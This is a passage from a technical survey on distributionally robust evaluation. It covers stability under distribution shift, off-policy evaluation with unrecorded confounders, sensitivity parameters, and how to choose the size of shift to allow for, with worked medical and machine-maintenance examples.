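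Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator avoids this slowdown across a class of distributions with similar tails. Lighter tails make the problem worse at a given threshold because the high-loss episodes that determine the answer are rarer.

A useful check is the effective number of episodes behind the estimate, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. If 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes under policy A were costly, this number is 900 at a threshold of 2 but only about 123 at a threshold of 9. A low number is a reason to distrust the estimate, which can still be wrong when the number is high because the data may be missing some outcomes. If the threshold is above the highest recorded cost, the estimate is infinite, but this does not show that the policy is robust to costs outside the record.

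### Letting only some variables change

Unrestricted reweighting is often too pessimistic because it can combine changes that would never happen together and select episodes just because they went badly. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that very small shifts of this kind can usually reverse the sign of a statistical estimate, and recommends restricting the shifts to a plausible class.

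For models whose predictions are scored only as right or wrong, unrestricted stability depends only on the error rate, because the tilt gives all errors the same extra weight. Namkoong and colleagues compared three models with almost equal error rates, trained on a 2015 health survey to predict whether people with low incomes had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. The models were LightGBM and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. With unrestricted reweighting, all three would have a stability of about 0.24 at the chosen threshold of 44% errors, and LightGBM's would be slightly higher than the others'.

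Instead, they let the distribution of only a few core variables shift, including health status, employment and the number of home visits by health professionals. The distribution of everything else, given those variables, stayed the same. A second model estimated the average error for each combination of core variables, and the stability formula used these averages as losses.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
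|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

In later surveys, up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate while the other two models stayed accurate. LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which had changed a great deal. Measuring stability on the 2015 data alone had correctly identified it as the weakest model.

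The finer ranking was less informative. Logistic regression and random forest performed similarly in later years even though their stabilities differed by 0.26, and Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too conservative for such close comparisons. The sizes of the gaps were also misleading, since LightGBM's stability was only 0.07 below random forest's but it performed much worse.

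Restricting the shift to one variable can also show whether a result is sensitive to that variable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler show this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with nearly identical regression lines. In one data set, the points scatter around a straight line. The s-value is 0.465 if anything may shift, but 0 if only the distribution of the input may shift, because no change in the mix of inputs makes the slope zero. In another, the points follow a curve, so the slope of the fitted line depends on which inputs are common, and the s-value is 0.63 in both cases. Once the analyst knows which variable matters, summary statistics for that variable in the new context may be enough to correct the estimate.

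Some realistic changes affect a decision but not the people it concerns, as when a hospital orders fewer blood tests for the same kinds of patients. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) therefore divides the variables into three groups. The distribution of the first group stays fixed, the distribution of the second given the first may change, and the distribution of the third given the other two stays fixed. The analyst chooses a share of the population, such as half, instead of a KL radius, and looks for the subgroup of that size with the highest average loss.

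Here is an invented example with a diagnostic model that has an overall error rate of 11.5%:

| Patients | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, tested | 40% | 5% |
| Young, untested | 10% | 15% |
| Old, tested | 40% | 10% |
| Old, untested | 10% | 40% |

Without restrictions, the worst half contains all the untested patients and three quarters of the old patients who had a test. Its error rate is 17%, but 80% of its patients are old. If the age mix must stay the same, the worst half contains equal numbers from both age groups, with untested patients selected first, and its error rate is 15.5%. This second rate measures the effect of a change in testing, whereas the 17% also includes the effect of an older population. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same effect with a real diagnostic model, where an unrestricted shift in the features substantially changed the ages and a shift in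 test orders did not.

Such restrictions make the estimate less pessimistic, but they don't extend it to kinds of cases missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, which involves events that never happen in the emergency department. The estimate also depends on choosing the right variables to hold fixed. If the analysts of the health survey had held the number of home visits fixed, they might have missed LightGBM's main weakness.

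### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, address the support problem by allowing the recorded cases themselves to change. Their measure charges a price $\theta_1$ for moving cases, multiplied by the squared distance moved, and a price $\theta_2$ for reweighting them. Stability is the lowest total price of a change that raises the mean cost to the threshold. With a KL-type charge for reweighting, it equals

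$$\max_{h\ge0}\left\{hy-\theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{\theta_2}\max_z\bigl(hC(z)-\theta_1 d(z,Z)\bigr)\right)\right]\right\}.$$

For each recorded case $Z$, the inner maximum chooses the altered case $z$ that best balances extra loss against the distance $d(z,Z)$. The rest of the formula is an exponential tilt, as before. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, no case can move, and the result is $\theta_2$ times the KL stability. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, cases can move but their weights stay the same.

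Probability can now be moved to a case with the unrecorded cost of 200 at a finite price. Suppose that case is at a squared distance of 3 from policy B's free cases, and both prices are 1. Moving 0.4% of the probability from the free cases to that case raises B's mean cost from 1.2 to 2, at a price of $0.004\times3=0.012$. B's stability is therefore at most 0.012, compared with 0.51 when only the weights could change.

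This requires knowing the policy's loss on cases that nobody recorded. For a prediction model, Blanchet and colleagues alter the inputs, keep the recorded label and run the model again. For a policy, the analyst would need a simulator that handles the altered cases correctly. The analysis can't cover an outcome whose cause is not among the features, because there is no feature to alter.

Measured stability also depends on the ratio of the penalty for moving cases to the penalty for reweighting them. Blanchet and colleagues compared ordinary training with two robust methods on predictions of income in California. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs, gave the highest stability when the penalty for moving cases was low. A method that puts more weight on cases with high losses did better when the penalty for reweighting was low. They found the same pattern for health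 insurance and for deaths from COVID-19 in Brazil. Reporting stability for several ratios is therefore more informative than reporting it for one.

Shifting one feature at a time can reveal which inputs a model depends on too heavily. In the income task, one of the most sensitive features recorded whether a person was American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training on this feature alone improved that group's accuracy more than doing so on all the racial features.

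### Planning for a conditional shift alone

A hospital can usually see the mix of its own patients before it adopts a treatment policy, so it can correct for the covariate shift directly instead of assuming the worst. It can't see in advance whether its patients will respond differently from similar patients in the original data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, therefore keep the distribution of recorded features fixed and let the distribution of outcomes given those features vary within a KL radius. The worst-case value of a policy is the average, over all patients, of the worst expected outcome within that radius.

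Suppose half of all patients always gain 10 points from a treatment and the other half always gain nothing, so the mean is 5. If the radius of 0.1 applies to features and outcomes together, the worst case raises the share of patients who gain nothing to 72%, and the mean falls to 2.8. If only outcomes given features can shift, the mean stays at 5, because patients with the same features all have the same outcome. When outcomes vary among patients with the same features, the small-radius rule applies to each such group separately, so only the variation within groups affects the worst case.

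Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, use two radii, one for the mix of cases and one for the outcomes. Their example is a campaign to increase voter turnout, where both the population and the effect of each kind of reminder may have changed since the last election. They found that a single joint radius can fail when outcomes are only success or failure. All failures receive the same extra weight, as in the health survey, so training for the worst case produces the same policy as ordinary training. Separate radii avoid this problem, but the analyst has to justify both.

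The method of Wang, Ren and colleagues also learns a policy, by choosing the one in a given class with the highest estimated worst-case value. They prove that the chosen policy's worst-case value falls short of the best in the class by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. The proof assumes that every action had some minimum chance of being chosen for every kind of patient, and that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Medical records often do not meet the second condition, for example when a doctor chooses a milder treatment because a patient looks frail but does not record the frailty.

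## Judging a policy from logged data with unrecorded causes

A hospital can rarely try out a treatment policy just to learn how good it is, but it usually has a log of what its doctors decided and how the patients fared. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a log to estimate the return of a *target policy*, $\pi$, when the decisions were made by a different policy, the *logging policy*, $\pi_0$.

### Weighting cases by the probability of their action

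The standard estimate weights each logged outcome by how much more often the target policy would have taken the same action:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

$x_i$ denotes the recorded features of case $i$, $a_i$ the action and $r_i$ the outcome. The probability in the denominator is the action's *propensity*. A patient who received a rare treatment gets a large weight, because this patient represents many similar patients who received something else.

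Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and a clinician treated 100 of them. Of the treated patients, 60 recovered, as did 40 of the untreated patients. If the target policy treats everyone, each treated patient has a weight of $1/0.5=2$ and each untreated patient has a weight of zero, so the estimated recovery rate is $2\times60/200=0.60$. For a policy that treats nobody, the same calculation gives 0.40.

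The method needs some cases of every action the target policy might take. If the clinician had treated only 1% of such patients, each would have a weight of 100 and the result would depend on a handful of recoveries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that off-policy data alone do not justify a causal reading. The recorded outcome must be the one the recorded action produces, and the record must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

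Unrecorded frailty breaks the last condition. Suppose half of the 200 patients are frail, and the clinician treats them less often than the others:

| Patients | Share treated | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2/3 | 75% | 60% |
| Frail | 1/3 | 30% | 30% |

About 67 of the 100 treated patients are strong and 33 are frail, so $50+10=60$ recover, as in the log. But treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 52.5%, and treating nobody would give 45%. The treatment appears to raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points but actually raises it by 7.5. A larger log would reduce the random variation in the estimate but leave this error. If the record included frailty, the weights would be 1.5 for strong patients and 3 for frail ones, and the estimate would be correct.

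### Limiting the influence of a hidden cause

An analyst who doesn't know about the frailty can still ask how strong such a cause would have to be to matter. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits its influence on the decision. Let $e(x)$ be the probability of treatment given the record, and $e(x,u)$ the probability given the record and the hidden cause $u$. The model assumes that

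$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

The sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which the hidden cause can raise or lower the odds of treatment. At $\Lambda=1$, the hidden cause has no influence on treatment. The model does not limit how strongly the hidden cause affects the outcome.

The inequality translates directly into a range for the weights. A treated patient's true weight, $1/e(x,u)$, lies between

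$$1+\frac1\Lambda\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Lambda\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}.$$

In the example, the recorded odds are 1. With $\Lambda=2$, the true probability of treatment lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The clinician's treatment rates are exactly at the two probability limits.

Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares two patients with the same record, rather than one patient with the average, and assumes that their odds of treatment differ by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. The clinician in the example treats strong patients at odds of 2 to 1 and frail ones at odds of 1 to 2, so $\Gamma=4$ but $\Lambda=2$. In general, the smallest valid values of the two parameters satisfy $\Lambda \le \Gamma \le \Lambda^2$. Some papers write $\Gamma$ for the parameter of the marginal model, so the symbol alone does not show which model a paper uses.

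### Simple bounds and sharp bounds

With $\Lambda=2$, the lowest recovery rate comes from giving recoveries as little weight as possible and failures as much as possible. If we divide by the total weight, the bounds for treating everyone are

$$\frac{60\times1.5}{60\times1.5+40\times3}\approx0.43\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{60\times3}{60\times3+40\times1.5}=0.75.$$

These bounds are valid but wider than necessary. The 100 treated patients must represent all 200, so their weights must average 2. The weights average 2.1 in the lower bound above and 2.4 in the upper bound, and no hidden cause could produce either average.

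With the correct average, the total weight is 200. For the lower bound, each recovery keeps its weight of 1.5, for a total of 90, and the 40 failures share the remaining 110, or 2.75 each. For the upper bound, each failure has a weight of 1.5, for a total of 60, and the 60 recoveries share 140. The bounds are therefore

$$\frac{90}{200}=0.45\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{140}{200}=0.70.$$

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning no narrower bounds are valid for the same data and $\Lambda$. For each end of the range, some hidden cause allowed by the model would produce both the observed log and exactly that recovery rate. The true rate of 52.5% lies within the bounds.

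Sixty of the treated patients recovered, so bounds of 0.45 and 0.70 mean that between 30 and 80 of the other 100 would have recovered if the clinician had treated them too. A doctor can judge whether 30 is plausible more easily than whether $\Lambda=2$ is.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed formula for sharp bounds that assigns the lowest weight to outcomes on one side of a quantile and the highest weight to those on the other. The formula assumes that outcomes are continuous. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, one group needs an intermediate weight, as in the calculation above. Using the formula unchanged would give an upper bound of 0.90 instead of 0.70.

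None of these bounds includes sampling error. With 100 treated patients, the observed recovery rate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the analyst still has to widen the range.

### The value of Lambda at which the preferred policy changes

To compare two policies, the analyst raises $\Lambda$ from 1 until the lower bound for the preferred policy meets the upper bound for the other.

| $\Lambda$ | Treat everyone, lower bound | Treat nobody, upper bound |
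|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The lines cross at $\Lambda=1.5$, so a hidden cause that changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5 could account for the entire 20-point advantage. How likely such a cause is depends on how strongly the recorded features influenced the decisions.

Beyond the crossing point, the log is no longer enough to tell which policy is better, but the preferred policy may still be better. In the example, the true $\Lambda$ is 2, and treating everyone is still better by 7.5 points. The worst case assumes that the hidden cause is as closely related to recovery as the data allow, but frailty is less closely related to recovery than that.

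### Why hidden causes do more damage in a sequence of decisions

A patient in intensive care receives many treatments in turn. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights for its steps:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}.$$

If a hidden cause pushes every decision in the same direction, the errors multiply too. Suppose doctors took the target policy's action half the time at each step, and 60% of the episodes that followed the policy throughout ended in recovery. With $\Lambda=1.2$, the simple normalised bounds are:

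| Steps influenced by the hidden cause | Bounds on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.38 to 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.04 to 0.98 |

A hidden cause of this strength hardly matters for a single decision, but after 20 decisions the log provides almost no information about the policy. Sharp bounds would be narrower, but *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) gives a small example in which the bias itself also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

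That paper's remedy is to assume that the hidden cause influences only one decision. This can be realistic when, for example, a doctor learns at admission that a patient has another illness and chooses the first treatment accordingly, but bases later decisions on measurements that are all in the record. Under this assumption, only one factor in the product is uncertain, so the bounds in the table above would stay at 0.56 to 0.64 however long the episode lasted.

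The assumption can easily fail, though. A doctor who knows about another illness on the first day probably still takes it into account on the third. Bounds that allow for only one affected decision may then be too narrow.

### Hidden causes without memory

A different restriction allows hidden causes at every step but requires them to be *memoryless*, meaning that each is drawn independently of earlier ones. The mood of whichever doctor is on duty might qualify, but a patient's frailty would not, because it persists from one step to the next.

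A sensitivity parameter is still needed under this restriction. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) constructs two environments with memoryless hidden causes that produce identical logs. Over $H$ steps with a maximum return of $H$, the target policy's returns in the two environments can differ by $H-2/H$. For ten steps the difference is 9.8 out of 10, and no amount of logged data would reveal which environment is the real one.

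With a sensitivity parameter, though, the memoryless case is far more manageable. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the true probability of each next state differ from the logged one by a factor between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. Because the hidden causes have no memory, the worst case can be found one step at a time, as in other robust Markov decision processes. The worst average value of the next state is

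$$\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V]+\left(1-\frac1\Lambda\right)\mathrm{CVaR}[V],$$

where CVaR is the average over the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the outcomes. With $\Lambda=2$, this is half the ordinary average plus half the average of the worst third. For the patients above, the ordinary average is 0.6, and the worst third consists entirely of failures. The result is 0.3, the same lower limit that we found for the untreated patients.

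The unrepaired machine, which breaks with probability 0.01 at each step, shows how much this helps. With $\gamma=0.99$, its expected return is 50.25. If $\Lambda=2$, the true probability of a breakdown at each step is between 0.005 and 0.02, and the expected return is between 33.6 and 66.9. This range is wide but still useful, even though the machine may run for hundreds of steps.

Bennett and colleagues also supply an estimator of these bounds with confidence intervals. Under certain conditions, errors in some of its components make the bounds too wide but still valid. They compared it with an estimate based only on worst-case values in ten repetitions of a simulated control problem with 20,000 logged transitions. Without hidden causes ($\Lambda=1$), their estimator had a mean squared error of 0.000005, compared with 0.00024 for the other estimate. With $\Lambda=2$, the errors were 0.0032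 and 0.0041, a small difference compared with the variation between repetitions. At that setting, the typical error is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main weakness is the assumption that hidden causes are drawn afresh at each step. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that evaluation is far more difficult when hidden causes persist, and that existing methods then give extremely conservative bounds. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the odds limit of the marginal sensitivity model to the logging policy at every step, and Bennett and colleagues point out that this line of work also relies on fresh draws. For most medical logs, an analyst should therefore ask whether the likely hidden cause is a lasting trait of the patient or changes from step to step. If it is a lasting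 trait, bounds that assume fresh draws may be too narrow.

### Learning a policy that allows for hidden causes

An analyst can also use the bounds to choose a policy, and the resulting policy depends on which worst-case criterion the analyst uses. Jin and colleagues compare two. *Max-min welfare* chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. *Max-min improvement* treats a patient only if the worst case with treatment is better than the best case without it.

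At $\Lambda=2$, the two criteria lead to different decisions for our 200 patients. The recovery rate lies between 0.45 and 0.70 if everyone gets the treatment, and between 0.30 and 0.55 if nobody does. Under max-min welfare, the hospital treats, because the worst case with treatment (0.45) is better than the worst case without it (0.30). Under max-min improvement, it withholds the treatment, because the worst case with treatment (0.45) is worse than the best case without it (0.55). A hospital that must not do worse than it would without the treatment should use max-min improvement, while max-min welfare suits one that has no reason to favour either option.

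Jin and colleagues prove that, for either criterion, the learned policy's worst-case score approaches the best score in its class as the log grows. On data from a job-training programme, the ordinary method recommended training for nearly everyone. As they raised $\Lambda$, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but low previous earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the ordinary method recommended enrolling no children, while theirs gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

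Max-min welfare can recommend a programme that the ordinary estimate doesn't support, if the worst case without the programme is bad enough. Such a recommendation is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that Head Start helped these children. Max-min improvement can't recommend such a programme when the choice of policies is unrestricted, because its lower bound on the benefit never exceeds the ordinary estimate.

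Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, optimise sharp bounds for any number of treatments. They prove that, with high probability, the true average outcome of every policy in the class is no worse than its estimated bound plus an error term. The guarantee holds only if the hidden cause's influence is within the chosen limit, and it can be very loose. For outcomes between $-1$ and 1, a limit of 2, 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the error term is about 0.48 before adding a penalty for the complexity of the policy class. The learned policy also may not have the best true outcome, because it is chosen for having the lowest upper bound on harm.

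In simulations, they compared their method with an ordinary one that ignores hidden causes and with an earlier robust method by Kallus and Zhou. The table gives the improvement over random treatment, averaged over ten runs. Both robust methods received the true value of $\Lambda$ ($\Gamma$ in the paper).

| True $\Lambda$ | Ordinary method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
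| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ordinary method performed best when the hidden cause was weak, so protecting against it reduced performance. The new method was clearly ahead at strengths of 4 and above. Kallus and Zhou's method optimises a looser bound on the improvement over a baseline, and it falls back on that baseline as $\Lambda$ grows. In a separate test with a true strength of 7, the new method still outperformed the ordinary one when the researchers set its limit as high as 100.

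They then used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create a hidden cause, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Because the original trial was randomised, they could still estimate the true effect of each learned policy on survival time. Their method found the best of the policies compared, and it did best with a limit of 24.

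The value of 24 is surprisingly high. If the four treatments were equally common before the deletions, the deletions changed the odds of receiving no treatment by a factor of only about three or four between patients with high and low pressure, so the true $\Lambda$ can't have been larger than that. The parameter seems to have worked partly as a general setting for caution, and not as a measure of the hidden cause. The method performed worse with very small limits. An analyst with an ordinary medical log could not have found the value of 24 this way, because doing so required knowing the true outcomes.

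### When the system does not execute the policy as designed

The weights correct for the difference between the logging policy and the target policy, but not for a new mix of patients. In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) account for a new mix by multiplying each outcome by its weight and then searching for the worst mix over the features that an expert expects to change. Limiting the search to those features is often realistic. In one set of business loans, only 4 of 28 features differed before and after 2006.

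The policy may also change between design and use. *Towards Robust Off-policy Learning for Runtime Uncertainty* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an advertising system that switches to a simple backup rule when traffic is too heavy for the learned policy to respond in time. The customers and their preferences stay the same, but the system no longer chooses actions with the probabilities it was designed to use.

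Their model resembles the limit on hidden causes. The probability of each action as executed, $\pi_u$, may differ from the designed probability $\pi_0$ by a factor of at most $e^\alpha$:

$$e^{-\alpha}\le\frac{\pi_u(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\le e^{\alpha}.$$

Xu and colleagues apply this limit to the logging policy and look for the target policy with the best worst-case estimate. If rewards are never negative, the worst-case estimate is at least $e^{-\alpha}$ times the original. With $\alpha=0.1$, an estimate of 0.60 falls to no less than 0.54. They report that policies trained this way compared favourably with ordinary ones in live tests on a shopping site.

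A limit on ratios cannot represent every deviation. If the designed policy gives an action a probability of zero, the executed probability must also be zero, whatever the value of $\alpha$. An emergency brake that overrides a self-driving car's policy may be exactly such an action. When engineers know the backup rule, they can calculate its effect directly. If the learned policy earns 0.60 per case, the backup earns 0.40, and the backup handles 5% of cases, the average is

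$$0.95\times0.60+0.05\times0.40=0.59.$$

This calculation uses the same average returns for all cases. If the backup takes over mainly at busy times, the engineers need separate averages for the cases that arrive then. They should also record which rule chose each action, because otherwise the next log will contain the wrong propensities.

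## Choosing how large a change to allow for

Every bound so far depends on a number the analyst must choose. Policy A incurs a cost of 10 in a tenth of its episodes, and the bound on its average cost is below the operator's limit of 2 at a KL radius of 0.04 but above it at 0.05. The log of 200 patients supports treating everyone if the sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$ is 1.4, but is inconclusive at 1.6.

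Data from the old context cannot show how large a change to allow for, so the analyst needs other information. Suppose a hospital's patients may now respond to treatment exactly as before or not at all. The old records are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample.

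### Confidence regions cover only sampling error

We can compute a radius from the old data alone by using the radius of a confidence region, a set of distributions that contains the true old distribution with, say, 95% probability. For policy A, whose only unknown is the probability of a costly episode, the 95% region after $n$ episodes has a KL radius of about $3.84/(2n)$. With 1,000 episodes the radius is 0.0019 and the worst-case mean cost is 1.19. With 100,000 episodes the radius is 0.000019 and the worst-case mean cost is 1.02.

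The radius shrinks because the analyst learns more about the old context, but the new context may still differ from it just as much. Li and colleagues point out that most theoretical guarantees for distributionally robust optimization require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the method protects against overfitting but not against a real shift. The radius of a confidence region is therefore the smallest worth considering.

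### Judging a break-even value

An analyst can put off choosing the size of the change by first computing the break-even value, such as policy A's stability of 0.044 or the log's crossing point of $\Lambda=1.5$. The analyst can then ask whether a change of that size is plausible.

The analyst should describe the break-even shift in ordinary terms. For policy A, this shift doubles the share of costly episodes from 10% to 20%. If those are the episodes in which a machine fails, a maintenance engineer may know whether failures have ever doubled. When many features are recorded, the analyst can compare their averages under the old weights and under the tilted weights that produce the break-even shift. The engineer should give a plausible range before seeing the break-even value, because it is easy to judge 0.044 large when the project depends on that judgment.

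### Differences among past contexts

Records from several earlier contexts give a more objective scale. The analyst measures the distance between each pair of successive contexts, such as one quarter and the next, and uses the largest distance as a benchmark. If the coming change is drawn from the same source as $N$ past ones, the chance that it exceeds all of them is $1/(N+1)$. This chance is about 8% with 12 past changes and 5% with 19. The formula doesn't apply to a different kind of change, such as a move to a new country when the past changes were all from one quarter to the next.

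Sampling noise inflates these distances. If an analyst sorts episodes into $k$ categories and compares two samples of size $n$ from the same distribution, the estimated KL divergence averages about $(k-1)/n$. With 50 categories and 1,000 episodes per sample, that is 0.049, more than policy A's break-even value, even though the true divergence is zero. The analyst can estimate this noise by comparing random halves of the data from a single context.

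### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

Analysts often have the features of the new cases but not their outcomes, so they can measure the covariate shift but not the conditional shift. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) investigates whether the covariate shift can be used to predict the size of the conditional shift.

Their data came from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. Most studies estimated an average treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating nobody. For each pair of sites, the researchers took the full data from one site and only the participants' features from the other, including age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then computed a 95% prediction interval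 for the second site's estimate and checked whether it contained the actual result.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the new site's result too rarely. Adjusting for the recorded features did not fix this, whether the researchers only reweighted participants to match the new site's averages or also modeled outcomes. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse than the unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Conditional shift was therefore common, even though the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments.

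To compare the two shifts, Jin and colleagues measure both in standard deviations. Let $\phi$ be the quantity whose average matters. For a policy's mean cost, it is simply the cost. For a treatment effect in an experiment that treats a share $\pi$ of participants, it is $Y/\pi$ for a treated participant and $-Y/(1-\pi)$ for an untreated one. Let $\phi_P(X)$ be its average in the old context among cases with features $X$. The conditional shift is

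$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_P(X))},$$

the average error of the old context's predictions in the new one, divided by the spread of those errors in the old one. For the covariate shift, let $m_\ell$ be the change in the average of feature $\ell$, counted in standard deviations of that feature in the old context. For $L$ uncorrelated features, the covariate shift is

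$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac{m_1^2+m_2^2+\dots+m_L^2}{L}}.$$

For most pairs of sites, the size of $t_{Y\mid X}$ was below $t_X$, and the two tended to be large for the same pairs. Both were generally larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

This need not conflict with earlier studies, such as one of welfare-to-work programmes in which recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites, because a feature can shift a lot without explaining any of those differences. If one site's participants are much older but the treatment works equally well at every age, adjusting for age does not change the estimate. The age gap is still evidence of how different the two populations are. Without the standardisation, the pattern disappears or the intervals become much wider.

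The result leads directly to a prediction interval. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate after adjusting for recorded features and $s$ is the standard deviation in the denominator of $t_{Y\mid X}$, the interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm t_X\,s.$$

Suppose policy A's costs barely depend on two recorded features, so adjusting for them leaves the mean at 1 and $s$ at 3. In the new context, the features' averages have moved by 0.12 and 0.16 standard deviations. Then $t_X=\sqrt{(0.0144+0.0256)/2}\approx0.14$, and the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.42. By the small-radius rule, a KL radius of $\rho$ raises the mean by up to $s\sqrt{2\rho}$, which equals the interval's half-width, $t_Xs$, when $\rho=t_X^2/2=0.01$.

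These intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases. Worst-case intervals based on a KL radius did too, but they were much wider, even though the researchers had set the radius with outcome data that a real analyst would lack. Some of the width came from using the 99th percentile of the divergences between sites as the radius. Replacing the factors $-1$ and $1$ on $t_Xs$ with percentiles of $t_{Y\mid X}/t_X$ from other hypotheses at the same sites gave coverage close to 95%, with intervals nearly as short as those calibrated with the true ratios.

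### Many small random shifts

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the old distribution consists of many small pieces of equal probability, and the weight of each randomly rises or falls. These changes affect recorded features and unrecorded causes alike, so the averages of both move by similar numbers of standard deviations. The outcome also depends on who received the treatment, which the experimenters assign in the same way everywhere. Because that part does not shift, the standardised conditional shift tends to be smaller than the standardised shift in the recorded features.

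The model also shows why a worst-case radius can be so pessimistic. Suppose there are 10,000 pieces and each independently gains or loses 20% of its weight at random. The KL divergence is about 0.02, so the worst case moves the mean by $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$ standard deviations. That would require every piece with an above-average value to gain weight and every piece with a below-average value to lose it. Because the changes are independent, most effects cancel and the mean typically moves by $0.2/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.002$ standard deviations.

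The model doesn't fully justify the factor of 1. Under the model, the ratio $t_{Y\mid X}/t_X$ is roughly normal when there are many features, with a standard deviation of at most 1. If the standard deviation were exactly 1, the ratio would stay between $-1$ and $1$ only 68% of the time. The high coverage in the two projects is therefore an empirical finding, since the ratios there were smaller than the model requires them to be. To reach a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest multiplying the normal quantiles by 0.75, which gives a factor of about 1.5 at 95%. For policy A, this raises the benchmark from 0.01 to about 0.022.

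The researchers restrict their claim to settings like these, where people try to keep everything the same but small differences arise by accident. The claim may fail if one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, or if someone changes the experimental materials. The danger is greatest when the organisers of a new context match its recorded features to those of the old one. Then $t_X$ is close to zero and the interval has almost no width, even though the unrecorded causes may differ by any amount.

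They also examined 13 participant panels, testing four hypotheses, from a study that had deliberately chosen diverse populations. The covariate shift still exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, this time by a wide margin, probably because the organisers had selected for diversity in observable characteristics. The intervals were therefore valid but far too wide. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine is further from the original setting, because a single cause, such as a motor that the simulator models badly, may dominate the shift. For such a move, $t_X$ is a useful reference point for the size of the shift but weak grounds for a guarantee.

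### Hiding a recorded variable

A sensitivity parameter needs a different benchmark, because it limits the influence of an unrecorded cause. Analysts usually pretend that a recorded variable is missing and measure the influence it would have had. Suppose that two equally large groups of patients have identical records except for age, and the clinician treats 60% of those under 70 and 40% of the older ones. Without age in the record, the treatment probability would be 50% for everyone. Hiding age changes the odds of treatment from 1.5 to 1 for the younger group and from 0.67 to 1 for the older one. Both odds change by a factor of 1.5, so age has a benchmark value of 1.5. The analyst repeats this for every recorded variable and takes the largest value.

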